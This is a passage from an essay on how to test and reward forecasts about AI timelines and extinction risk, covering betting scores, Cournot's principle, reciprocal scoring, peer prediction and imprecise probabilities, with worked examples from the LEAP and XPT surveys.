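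The LEAP survey offers a better comparison because the same people can answer the same question more than once. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held in April and May 2026. Despite the title, the question repeated from the previous summer is about AI's impact by 2040, not the date of AGI. Forecasters divided their probability among the levels of a scale that places credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

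| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

A forecaster's average level on a fixed scale, unlike a median date, should form a martingale, meaning that the forecaster shouldn't expect the next revision to move it up or down. Both skilled groups moved up, but individuals moved in both directions. Among the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest stayed within a level of their first answer. One revision over nine months is consistent with sensible people reacting to surprising news. But if the superforecasters' average kept rising towards the experts' round after round, they would have reason to ask why they hadn't moved the whole way at once.

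The same round asked when most LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. These figures are a baseline for testing later updates, but they can't show whether AGI timelines have been shrinking predictably.

### Consistent and wrong

A person who gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 0%, and keeps it there whatever the evidence, passes the tests. They give a probability of 100% to AGI not arriving by 2030, so the two probabilities add up to 100%. Their credence never moves and its uncertainty never falls, so there is no excess movement. Andrews likewise warns that AI systems can satisfy every axiom of rational choice with starting beliefs that "could be terrible".

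The test for whole distributions is just as easy to satisfy. Wilkinson and Ferro imagine comparing a well-calibrated sequence of forecasts with the outcome of an unrelated question. Only the last percentile would change, so the sequence would probably still pass, though its forecasts would be useless for that question.

A failed consistency check is more informative, because at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

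## How much can one outcome, or a few, prove about a forecast?

If AGI arrived in 2029, that would refute anyone who had given it a 0% chance of arriving by 2030, however consistent their forecasts were. A forecast of 2% would be easier to defend, because it allows for the event. We need a rule that connects probabilities with what happens before we can say how far an outcome counts against such a forecast.

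### Events that should not happen

Cournot's principle, the oldest such rule, is that an event with a very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (Galvan, 2024) traces it to Jacob Bernoulli's 1713 book. Antoine Augustin Cournot seems to have been the first to say explicitly, in 1843, that all of probability's predictive power comes from this rule. Émile Borel later called it "the only law of chance", and Kolmogorov included a version in his 1933 book.

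On this view, frequencies follow from probabilities rather than define them. If someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the chance that the share of heads will fall outside 48% to 52% is less than one in 10,000, so by Cournot's principle it won't. The principle also applies to one-off events, which von Mises's theory excluded.

However, it gives direct meaning only to probabilities close to 0 or 1, as Shafer (2010) notes in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*. A 40% forecast gets a meaning only as part of a theory that covers many events. People must also decide how small a probability they can neglect, and Borel used different limits for human, terrestrial and cosmic matters. AI's olympiad gold discredits the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast but not the experts' 8.6% if the limit is 5%, and it discredits neither if the limit is 1%.

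Galvan makes the principle more precise by defining a "practically certain" event as one that happens in nearly every trial of a long series. He then proves that at most one probability measure fits a given experiment. But this definition depends on repeated trials, which one-off events lack.

The words "in advance" matter because improbable things happen all the time. Every deal of a pack of cards produces an order that had almost no chance of coming up. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) adds that if people name enough improbable events, at least one may well happen. For example, if 38 independent events each have a probability of 2.3%, the chance that at least one happens is 59%.

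### A game against the forecaster

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proposed testing probabilities by a gambler's winnings instead of by whether an improbable event occurs. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk later developed his idea into game-theoretic probability, a version of probability theory based on betting games. Its central principle is that nobody who bets at a good forecaster's odds will multiply the money they risk by a large factor. The bettor can lose, and grows rich only if events go against the forecasts. This differs from a Dutch book, which wins whatever happens because the prices contradict one another.

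The bettor, known as the sceptic, starts with a capital of K₀ = 1. Each round n has three steps:

1. The forecaster announces a probability pₙ, which is also the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens.
2. The sceptic buys sₙ tickets at that price, or sells them, in which case sₙ is negative.
3. Everyone learns the outcome yₙ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and the sceptic's capital becomes

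Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ)

The sceptic must never risk debt, so they can buy at most Kₙ₋₁/pₙ tickets or sell at most Kₙ₋₁/(1 − pₙ). (*Defensive forecasting* adds an opening step in which both players see some background information.) The betting score, also called an e-value, is the sceptic's capital when they stop divided by their starting capital. The higher it is, the stronger the evidence against the forecaster.

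Nobody has to assume that the events have true probabilities, because the score depends only on forecasts, bets and outcomes. The forecaster can decide each morning what to forecast that day. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, says that the test is of whether the probabilities are good forecasts relative to the knowledge and skill of whoever is betting against them, not of whether they are objective or subjective.

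Ville's inequality limits how often a sceptic can win by luck. By the forecaster's own probabilities, every bet has an expected gain of zero, so the sceptic's capital is a martingale and its expected value stays at 1. Suppose the sceptic plans to stop as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. The expected capital is then at least 1/α times the probability of getting there. Since it cannot exceed 1,

P(capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

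If the forecaster's probabilities are right, a sceptic has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their money by 20, however they bet and whenever they stop. This limit applies to the most money the sceptic ever holds, but Shafer counts only the money left at the end as the betting score. A sceptic who turned $1 into $43 and then lost $41 has a score of 2.

A forecaster can lose this game by being badly calibrated. Shafer reports that a sceptic can bet so that either the frequency of events approaches the average forecast or the sceptic's capital becomes very large.

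Surviving a sceptic's bets proves much less. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, point out that a sceptic who bets too timidly will win nothing even against terrible forecasts. A forecaster who knows the sceptic's strategy can also survive without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose the sceptic must first say how many tickets they would trade at each price, and the number changes smoothly with the price. The forecaster announces 100% if the sceptic would buy at every price and 0% if the sceptic would sell at every price, and in either case the sceptic cannot profit. Otherwise there is a price at which the sceptic would trade no tickets, and the forecaster announces that price.

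### Betting on the olympiad

In 2022, a sceptic of the superforecasters' 2.3% probability could have bet $1 at those odds that AI would win olympiad gold by July 2025, and the bet would have returned about $43. At the experts' probability of 8.6%, it would have returned about $12. If AI had not won gold by then, the sceptic would have lost the dollar in either case. All-or-nothing bets of this kind reproduce Cournot's principle, because a bet on an event with probability α multiplies the stake by 1/α if the event happens.

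No fixed scale exists for interpreting these scores. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) suggests that a score of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. In *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, Vovk (2020) treats a score of about 3.2 as roughly equivalent to a p-value of 5%, and a score of 10 as roughly equivalent to 1%. A p-value is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

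A large score counts against the forecast, but it doesn't show that the sceptic had a better one. Only someone certain of the gold medal would have wanted to stake the whole dollar on it, and in 2022 that certainty would have been foolish. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a file-compression program that shortens a string of supposedly random bits. The shortening is strong evidence that the bits are not random, but the program is not a theory of where they came from.

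A better comparison sets one real forecast against another. Suppose the sceptic shares the experts' credence, q, and bets against the superforecasters' p. To make their capital grow as fast as possible over many such bets, they should buy just enough tickets to multiply it by

event happens: q / p

event does not happen: (1 − q) / (1 − p)

The sceptic would have bought 2.8 tickets for about 6 cents and kept the rest of the dollar. When AI won gold, their capital would have grown by a factor of 0.086/0.023, or 3.7. If AI had not won gold, they would have had 94 cents left.

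The logarithm of this factor is the difference between the two log scores:

ln(q/p) = ln q − ln p = −2.45 − (−3.77) = 1.32

The same is true if the event doesn't happen. When the sceptic reinvests their capital in one question after another, the factors multiply and the log scores add up. A forecaster's lead in total log score is therefore the logarithm of what they would have won by betting against their rival. (Metaculus's peer score is based on the same difference.)

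A factor of 3.7 is not much. Shafer adapts a scale from the statistician R. A. Fisher, on which a forecaster is "good" if the best competitor beats them by a factor of no more than 2, "fair" up to 5, "poor" up to 15 and "unacceptable" beyond that. On this one question, the superforecasters were "fair" compared with the experts. Compared with an uninformed forecast of 50%, which would have beaten them by a factor of 22, they were "unacceptable" and the experts were "poor". But someone who always says 50% would soon lose that lead on other questions.

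### Naming the bet first

The 43-fold gain overstates the sceptic's success. July 2025 stands out as a deadline only because AI won then. In 2022 the sceptic would have had to choose a deadline without knowing this, and would have lost their dollar if they had chosen the end of 2024. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* counts it as cheating to claim the winnings of a bet that one could have chosen only after seeing the outcome.

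The sceptic could have avoided choosing a deadline by buying a payoff that depends on how surprisingly early the medal comes. Let p now be the probability that the forecaster gave to a medal at least as early as the actual one. By the forecaster's own probabilities, a payoff of 1/√p − 1 is worth no more than a dollar, because

∫₀¹ (1/√p − 1) dp = 1

This formula, Shafer's preferred way of turning a p-value into a betting score, gives 5.6 against the superforecasters and 2.4 against the experts. The medal is therefore moderate evidence against the superforecasters' forecast of the date and weak evidence against the experts'. The factor of 3.7 between the groups also depends on the deadline. A strict comparison would use the probability each group gave to a first gold in 2025 itself.

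Choosing the question afterwards is a similar mistake. Under Shafer's rules, a sceptic who makes several separate bets must divide their total final capital by their total stakes. Suppose they had staked a dollar on a surprise in each of the tournament's 38 resolved questions and lost every bet except the one on olympiad gold at 2.3%. Their score would be 43.5/38, or 1.1, which is practically no evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on those questions. A sceptic who had backed the experts on all 38 would probably have ended with a factor well below 3.7.

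The sceptic also can't simply multiply their gains on questions that the forecaster answered all at once. Suppose a forecaster gives two AI milestones 2.3% each, and both happen. Multiplying would give a score of 1,890, but the forecaster has offered those odds on the pair only if they consider the milestones independent. If they think the milestones will arrive together or not at all, their probability for the pair is 2.3%, and the right score is 43. The sceptic can instead divide the dollar between the questions and average the scores, which is valid however the events are related. Multiplying is safe when the forecaster can revise each forecast after seeing the earlier outcomes.

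Economists face a version of this problem when they forecast inflation several periods ahead and publish a new forecast before the previous one has resolved. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) warns that they then can't use the simple product to draw conclusions whenever they like, and describes stricter stopping rules and smaller bets as remedies.

### Comparing forecasters as results arrive

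People who compare two forecasters tend to check the scores as questions resolve and stop once the difference seems convincing. Most standard tests assume that the number of questions was fixed beforehand. In a simulation, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, show that common tests meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time can do so up to 15% of the time if people stop when they please. A betting score lets them stop at any point, because a gambler can't make a fair game profitable by choosing when to leave. However, betting tests usually need more data to detect a real difference.

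Henzi and Ziegel's method bets against the claim that one forecaster's expected score is at least as good as another's. It assumes that the event has some probability, but not that anyone knows it. Under the Brier score, 2.3% is a better forecast than 8.6% whenever the event's probability is below their midpoint, 5.45%. To discredit the claim that the superforecasters had the better forecast, a sceptic must therefore win at odds of 5.45%, not 2.3%. If the sceptic again shares the experts' credence, the medal gives a score of

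0.086 / 0.0545 = 1.6

Under the log score, the dividing line is 4.8% and the result is 1.8. So the medal is stronger evidence that 2.3% was too low than that the experts' forecast was the better one.

Over a series of questions, Henzi and Ziegel test whether one forecaster is at least as good as the other every time. Few people would believe this about two unrelated forecasters, and refuting it shows only that the other forecaster was better at least once. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test which forecaster is better on average. They compared the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Las Vegas was better, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. Their forecasts were not always close, differing by 3 to 12 percentage points on the seven games of the 2019 World Series.

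A steadier advantage would show up sooner. Durand and Wintenberger (2025), in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures*, derive the minimum number of questions needed in a common kind of test, where the sceptic never stakes more than half their capital. If one forecaster's Brier score were better by exactly 0.01 on every question, the sceptic would still need at least about 600 questions to multiply their money by 20.

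### Is an inflated rare risk undetectable?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score.

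We can reproduce this with a standard formula. If d is F's average advantage per question and V is the variance of the difference between their scores on one question, the number needed is about

N = 1.645² × V / d²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. F and G differ only when the true probability p is below 1%. The expected Brier advantage of an honest report is then (0.01 − p)², so over all questions it averages

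d = ∫₀^0.01 (0.01 − p)² dp = 0.01³/3 = 0.00000033

For the log score, d is about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025. When the forecasters answer separate questions, the effect of luck on ordinary questions is much larger than these advantages. V is 0.078 for the Brier score and 0.5 for the log score, so telling the forecasters apart would take about 2 trillion questions with the Brier score and 2 billion with the log score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the log score is lower because they estimated only orders of magnitude and dropped the constants.

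Nearly all of that luck comes from giving F and G different questions. The calculations below are not Narayanan and Kapoor's. If both forecasters answer the same questions, as people do in a tournament, their scores are identical on 99% of them, and an unexpected outcome on one of those worsens both scores equally. V falls to about 0.000025 for the log score and 0.0000000033 for the Brier score. If the questions are also limited to events with true probabilities below 1%, the number of questions needed falls by another factor of 100.

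| Questions | Needed under the log score | Needed under the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different sets, all probabilities | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same set, all probabilities | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same set, only probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The formula gives slightly too few questions for the last two rows, because only about five of a thousand such events would happen, and the bell curve describes so few events poorly. Correcting for this raises the last row to about 1,400 and 1,000, and the row above it in proportion. A determined research group could still ask that many questions.

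### Counting things that don't happen

G's exaggeration is also mild, since the events that G rounds up to 1% have an average probability of 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about much larger errors, such as saying 1% when the truth is one in a million. Larger errors are easier to detect. Each time such an event fails to happen, someone who bet on the one-in-a-million forecast against the 1% forecast multiplies their capital by

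0.999999 / 0.99 = 1.0101

After about 300 independent events that do not happen, the capital has grown 20-fold. Ruling out smaller exaggerations takes more events. It takes about 3,000 non-events to favour a forecast of one in a million over a forecast of one in 1,000 by 20 to 1, and about 30,000 to favour it over one in 10,000 by the same ratio. In general, the number of non-events needed is roughly 3 divided by the probability to be ruled out.

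A single event can reverse this result, because outcomes can reveal an underestimate of a rare risk much faster than an overestimate. If one of the events happens after the first 300 have not, the odds shift by a factor of 10,000 in favour of the person who said 1%, from 20 to 1 against them to 500 to 1 for them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this asymmetry.

We will get at most one outcome for extinction caused by AI. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03. To favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1, it would take 113 independent events that were given the same two forecasts and did not happen. Extinction would favour the experts by a factor of about 8.

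Forecasters would therefore have to show their accuracy on other rare events. Someone could easily write 300 questions about unlikely events in the coming year, such as coups, dam failures and the deaths of particular heads of state. Most would resolve within months, and the answers could show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks in general. But a forecaster could be accurate about dams and still exaggerate the dangers of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who study AI risk have this kind of bias.

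Questions about rare AI disasters would be more relevant. A researcher could ask, for each of 50 countries and each of the next six years, whether an AI system will cause a nationwide power cut. That makes 300 questions, but the outcomes would be strongly correlated because the same few companies supply AI models to much of the world. Together they might provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can yet tell from a track record who exaggerates the risk of extinction from AI. The obstacle is a shortage of comparable, independent events, which better scoring cannot fix.

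## How can a forecast be rewarded if nobody can score it in time?

People usually research a question more carefully if they are paid for accuracy, but the organiser can't pay them until the outcome is known. Waiting also distorts forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect a reward for predicting it. Suppose a forecaster has credence p in extinction and reports x. They receive a dollar minus their Brier score if humanity survives, and nothing otherwise.

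expected reward = p × 0 + (1 − p) × (1 − x²)

derivative with respect to x = −2(1 − p)x

best report: x = 0

The derivative is negative for every x above 0, so a higher report always lowers the expected reward. Forecasters with credences of 0.38%, 3% and 50% should all report zero. The Brier score is proper, but paying it only to survivors makes the reward improper. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes the same problem in business, where an analyst who expects not to be paid if a firm goes bankrupt does best to report that the firm is safe.

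Uncertainty about payment is harmless if it doesn't depend on the outcome. For example, a research funder could ask for forecasts of whether ten studies would replicate, then repeat only one of them, chosen at random. Honest forecasts would still earn the most on average. Now suppose the chance of payment is a if the event happens and b if it doesn't. The best report under the Brier score is then

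x = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

which equals p only if a and b are the same. The distortion therefore extends to disasters that many people would survive. Someone with a 10% credence in a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, who thinks it would halve their chance of payment, should report 5.3%.

A distant deadline reduces the value of the reward equally for both outcomes, so forecasters still do best by being honest, but they have little reason to do research. Most of today's forecasters will not live to collect a reward paid in 2101.

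Some questions never resolve. A government considering a law on AI testing wants to know the risk with and without the law, but only one of those futures will happen. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) discuss a similar question about Covid mask mandates. An ordinary conditional forecast would mislead, because governments tend to require masks when deaths are high. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This isolates the policy's effect, but nobody can check the answer.

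### Predicting the other panel

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions. It works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two panels that cannot communicate.
2. The members of each panel research the question and submit their forecasts.
3. The organiser finds each panel's median forecast.
4. Each forecaster receives a reward that is larger the closer their forecast is to the other panel's median.

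The organiser can pay everyone within days, even for a forecast about 2100, but it is hard to make sure that forecasters do best by working out the right answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Each of these answers is an equilibrium, because if everyone gives it, nobody gains by changing their answer alone.

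The two lazy equilibria disappear if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious work, and expects anyone who does that work to reach the same answer. The others can then win only by doing the work themselves. The second assumption is more demanding, because the evidence must lead everyone to the same number.

A more general model leads to a similar conclusion. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Their best report is

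f = (α × best estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the other forecasts) / (α + π)

If the forecaster expects other people's research to be unbiased, and nobody had any information before starting, the two quantities in the brackets are equal. The forecaster should then report their best estimate, and a larger prize encourages more research.

Karger and colleagues also consider how forecasters might depart from this ideal. Someone might ignore a useful article because the other panel is unlikely to find it. They reply that large panels rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The finder must still persuade enough colleagues to move the median. They suggest requiring visible contributions to the panel's discussions to discourage laziness, and keeping members anonymous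 and using more than two panels to discourage cheating.

### Two experiments and a tournament

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by matching the outcomes, another by matching the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and the control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The errors below are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better.

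| Group | Median error, best guesses | Median error, whole range of forecasts | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Matching the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on best guesses. It did slightly worse when forecasters also had to say how high or low each quantity might go, but it did better than the control group on both measures.

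However, the participants were predicting superforecasters, not people like themselves. Lehmann points out that they may have expected the superforecasters to be much closer to the truth than themselves, which would have given them an unusually strong reason to be accurate. The instructions also told them that accuracy was the best way to win. The experiment is good evidence that people will work to match a group they trust on short-term questions, but weaker evidence about two equally skilled panels, who might find it easier to guess each other's habits.

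The second experiment used two such panels. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, with and without each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They thought a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year, and that a $20 billion vaccine prize would save almost none.

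Nobody can check those estimates directly, but later studies of similar policies agreed with some of them, such as the low ranking for a ban on large gatherings. The studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their forecasters had considered a stricter order than many that American authorities imposed.

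The forecasts of total deaths, which did resolve, were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams' agreement was not enough to make their forecasts accurate, though a forecaster could be wrong about the total and still right about which policies would help most.

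After the experiment, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by an average of 15%. Seven forecasters said they had used their own team's median to predict the other team's, even if it was wrong.

The XPT also rewarded forecasters for predicting one another, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A plan published earlier that year, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), pairs each long-term question with a second question about the other panel's median, so that forecasters get some feedback quickly. The tournament's forecasts of extinction remained far apart, which suggests that most people weren't just copying an obvious answer and casts doubt on the assumption that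 everyone who studies the question carefully will reach the same number.

### Other payments that need no outcome

Peer prediction asks each person for an answer and pays them according to how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose the risk from AI is either high or low, with equal probability, and each expert's research points to the right answer 70% of the time. An expert whose research points to "high" should expect another expert's research to do the same with probability

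0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

An expert whose research points to "low" should put the chance that a randomly chosen, honest colleague will say "high" at 42%. The organiser therefore treats the answer "high" as a 58% forecast that the colleague will say "high", treats "low" as a 42% forecast of the same thing, and applies a proper scoring rule. If the colleague answers honestly, the expert gets the best expected score by also answering honestly.

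The experts can score better by all saying "high" than by answering honestly. Honest experts have an expected Brier score of 0.58 × 0.42, or 0.24. If everyone says "high" regardless of their research, the score improves to 0.42², or 0.18. In an experiment that Lehmann reviews, players of a simple version of this game quickly learned to coordinate on dishonest answers, while people who received a flat fee were more honest. The experiment's design favoured the flat fee, because honesty required no effort and the players had many rounds to learn to coordinate.

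To run peer prediction, the organiser must know what everyone believed before they did any research. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, removes this requirement. Respondents give their own answer and predict what share of the panel will give each answer. They are rewarded for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of a panel say that the chance of extinction from AI is above 1%, when the average prediction was 50%. They each receive ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, for that answer, and those who disagreed receive ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so they should expect it to be more common than the average prediction.

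The original version needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, and people can coordinate against it too. In most experiments on it, researchers told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one experiment, people whose donations were real gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked what they would donate said 77%. A third group, who had been told that honesty paid, said 47%. This is evidence that telling people honesty pays makes their answers more honest, but it is little evidence of whether the formula would keep experienced forecasters honest.

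Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each new forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. If a forecaster moved the market from q₀ to q, and the last forecast was r, they receive

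r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Someone who moves the market from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 if it ends at 25%, and loses 0.037 if it ends at 10%. If everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody earns anything, so this market gives people less reason to coordinate than peer prediction does.

A forecaster could still try to mislead the people who come later. The market therefore pays a flat fee to the last few forecasters, so everyone else has several people between them and the final forecast. If those people bring enough new information, one misleading report will hardly affect the final forecast.

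| Method | What earns the reward | What it assumes about information |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Being close to the other panel's median | Careful research leads people to the same answer |
| Peer prediction | Giving an answer that predicts a colleague's | Everyone starts with the same beliefs, and the organiser knows them |
| Bayesian truth serum | Giving an answer that is more common than predicted, and predicting the shares | Everyone starts with the same beliefs, but the organiser need not know them |
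| Self-resolving market | Moving the forecast towards the final one | Everyone starts with the same beliefs, and each person has separate evidence |

These assumptions fit AI extinction badly. Superforecasters and AI experts start with different beliefs, and much of their evidence is the same published arguments, so a hundredth forecaster may add little that the first ten didn't know.

Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend them yet, mainly because participants struggle to understand them. Simple methods have more encouraging evidence. In one study of unlikely events, scoring people against a combination of everyone's forecasts improved their accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

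### What if everyone is wrong together?

Reciprocal scoring works less well once forecasters know roughly what the other panel will say. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that forecasters in later tournaments could anchor on the medians published after the 2022 tournament. If they adjusted those figures only slightly, their answers would converge without any new evidence.

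This can happen even if everyone does careful research. Suppose the published median for extinction is 3%, and a forecaster's own research points to 11%. She trusts the two figures equally, so her credence is 7%. She expects the other panel's research to point to 7% on average, and its members to give equal weight to the published 3%. She therefore expects them to report about 5%, so she will earn more by reporting 5% than 7%. But if they reason the same way, they will report about 4%, so she should report 4%. If everyone continues this reasoning, their reports all return to 3%, and the organiser learns nothing from their research.

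Caring about accuracy as well as the prize limits the damage. If everyone gives the two equal weight, the forecaster in this example should settle on 5.7%. Karger and colleagues avoid the problem in their model by assuming that nobody starts with any information, which is a reasonable simplification for a new question but not for one whose previous answers are public. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the same pull towards shared starting beliefs when people predict someone who can't see their forecast.

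Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock agree that reciprocal scoring fails if forecasters can guess the other side's opinions without studying the question. They recommend using superforecasters partly because superforecasters' opinions are supposed to be hard to guess. But anyone can now look up what superforecasters said in 2022 about extinction from AI.

Shared bias is harder to fix. Suppose both panels consist of people who have worried about AI for years, and both medians are 10%, although the evidence supports only 1%. A forecaster who says 10% will earn nearly the full reward, while one who notices the mistake and says 1% will lose money unless the other panel notices it too. Two complacent panels that both said 0.01% would create the same problem.

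Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. That is a good answer for elections or oil prices, where a biased forecaster would soon have a bad record, but it is less convincing for extinction, on which no forecaster has a record. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research brings forecasters closer to the truth on this question. If they are right, a larger prize would increase effort but not accuracy.

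Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that two panels may agree because they share a misconception. They call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces random variation or bias, or predicts results that people can check. One of their proposals is to test whether the panels' predictions of each other also predict events over the next year or two. They expected these predictions to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary forecasts over longer periods, but had no data on this yet.

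### A prediction about a panel is not a prediction about the world

Forecasts of other people's opinions are also easy to misread. A LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and experts forecast what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels and finds cures for cancer. The average forecast for that scenario was 23%, but the first report on LEAP, in 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

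Yarrow Bouchard explained the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should give the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure. The answer is a predicted share of votes, so it doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks any scenario is.

Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a probability of p, and expects a share s of the panel to choose it if it happens and a share t if it doesn't. The expected share is

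p × s + (1 − p) × t

Very different beliefs about AI can therefore produce the same 23%:

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The two numbers are sure to match only if the panel's verdict will be unanimous and correct. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP uses squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. If it used absolute error, the panellist in the first row should answer 16%, because there is a 90% chance that the share will be 16%.

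The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to explain that the 23% is the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The institute had good reason to ask about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote will settle the question for scoring. The panellists will also vote after seeing what happened, whereas under reciprocal scoring both panels answer before anyone knows the outcome.

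The correction can't show how the panellists understood the question, which came with several pages of description. At least one of them later said he had misread it. Adding a direct question about the probability of each scenario would have shown what the experts believed about AI, and the institute could still have scored their predictions of the vote.

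## Should the forecast be one number or a range?

Surveys of AI risk usually ask each forecaster for a single number. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. One would not give a single number and said only that the chance was between 0.1% and 50%.

Defenders of imprecise probability would accept that answer. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley held that a credence can be a range or a set of probabilities, because thin evidence may not support one number over all others. A forecaster who says exactly 3% must think extinction slightly less likely than winning a 32-ticket raffle with one ticket (3.1%) and slightly more likely than winning a 34-ticket raffle with one ticket (2.9%). Hardly anyone has evidence that supports such fine comparisons.

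A single number also leaves out how much evidence lies behind it. Someone might give heads a 50% chance after watching a coin land thousands of times, or because they know nothing about the coin. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau et al., 2026) makes the same point about predictions made by machine-learning systems.

On this view, a person's credence is the set of all the probabilities that their evidence leaves open. Each member of the set obeys the usual rules, so anyone who gives an event 0.1% to 10% must give its opposite 90% to 99.9%. De Finetti used a single price for a ticket, but Walley allowed two, the highest at which a person would buy and the lowest at which they would sell. Someone with a range of 0.1% to 10% would buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens for up to 0.1 cents, would sell it for 10 cents or more, and need not trade at prices in between.

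### Ranges, confidence intervals and confidence ratings

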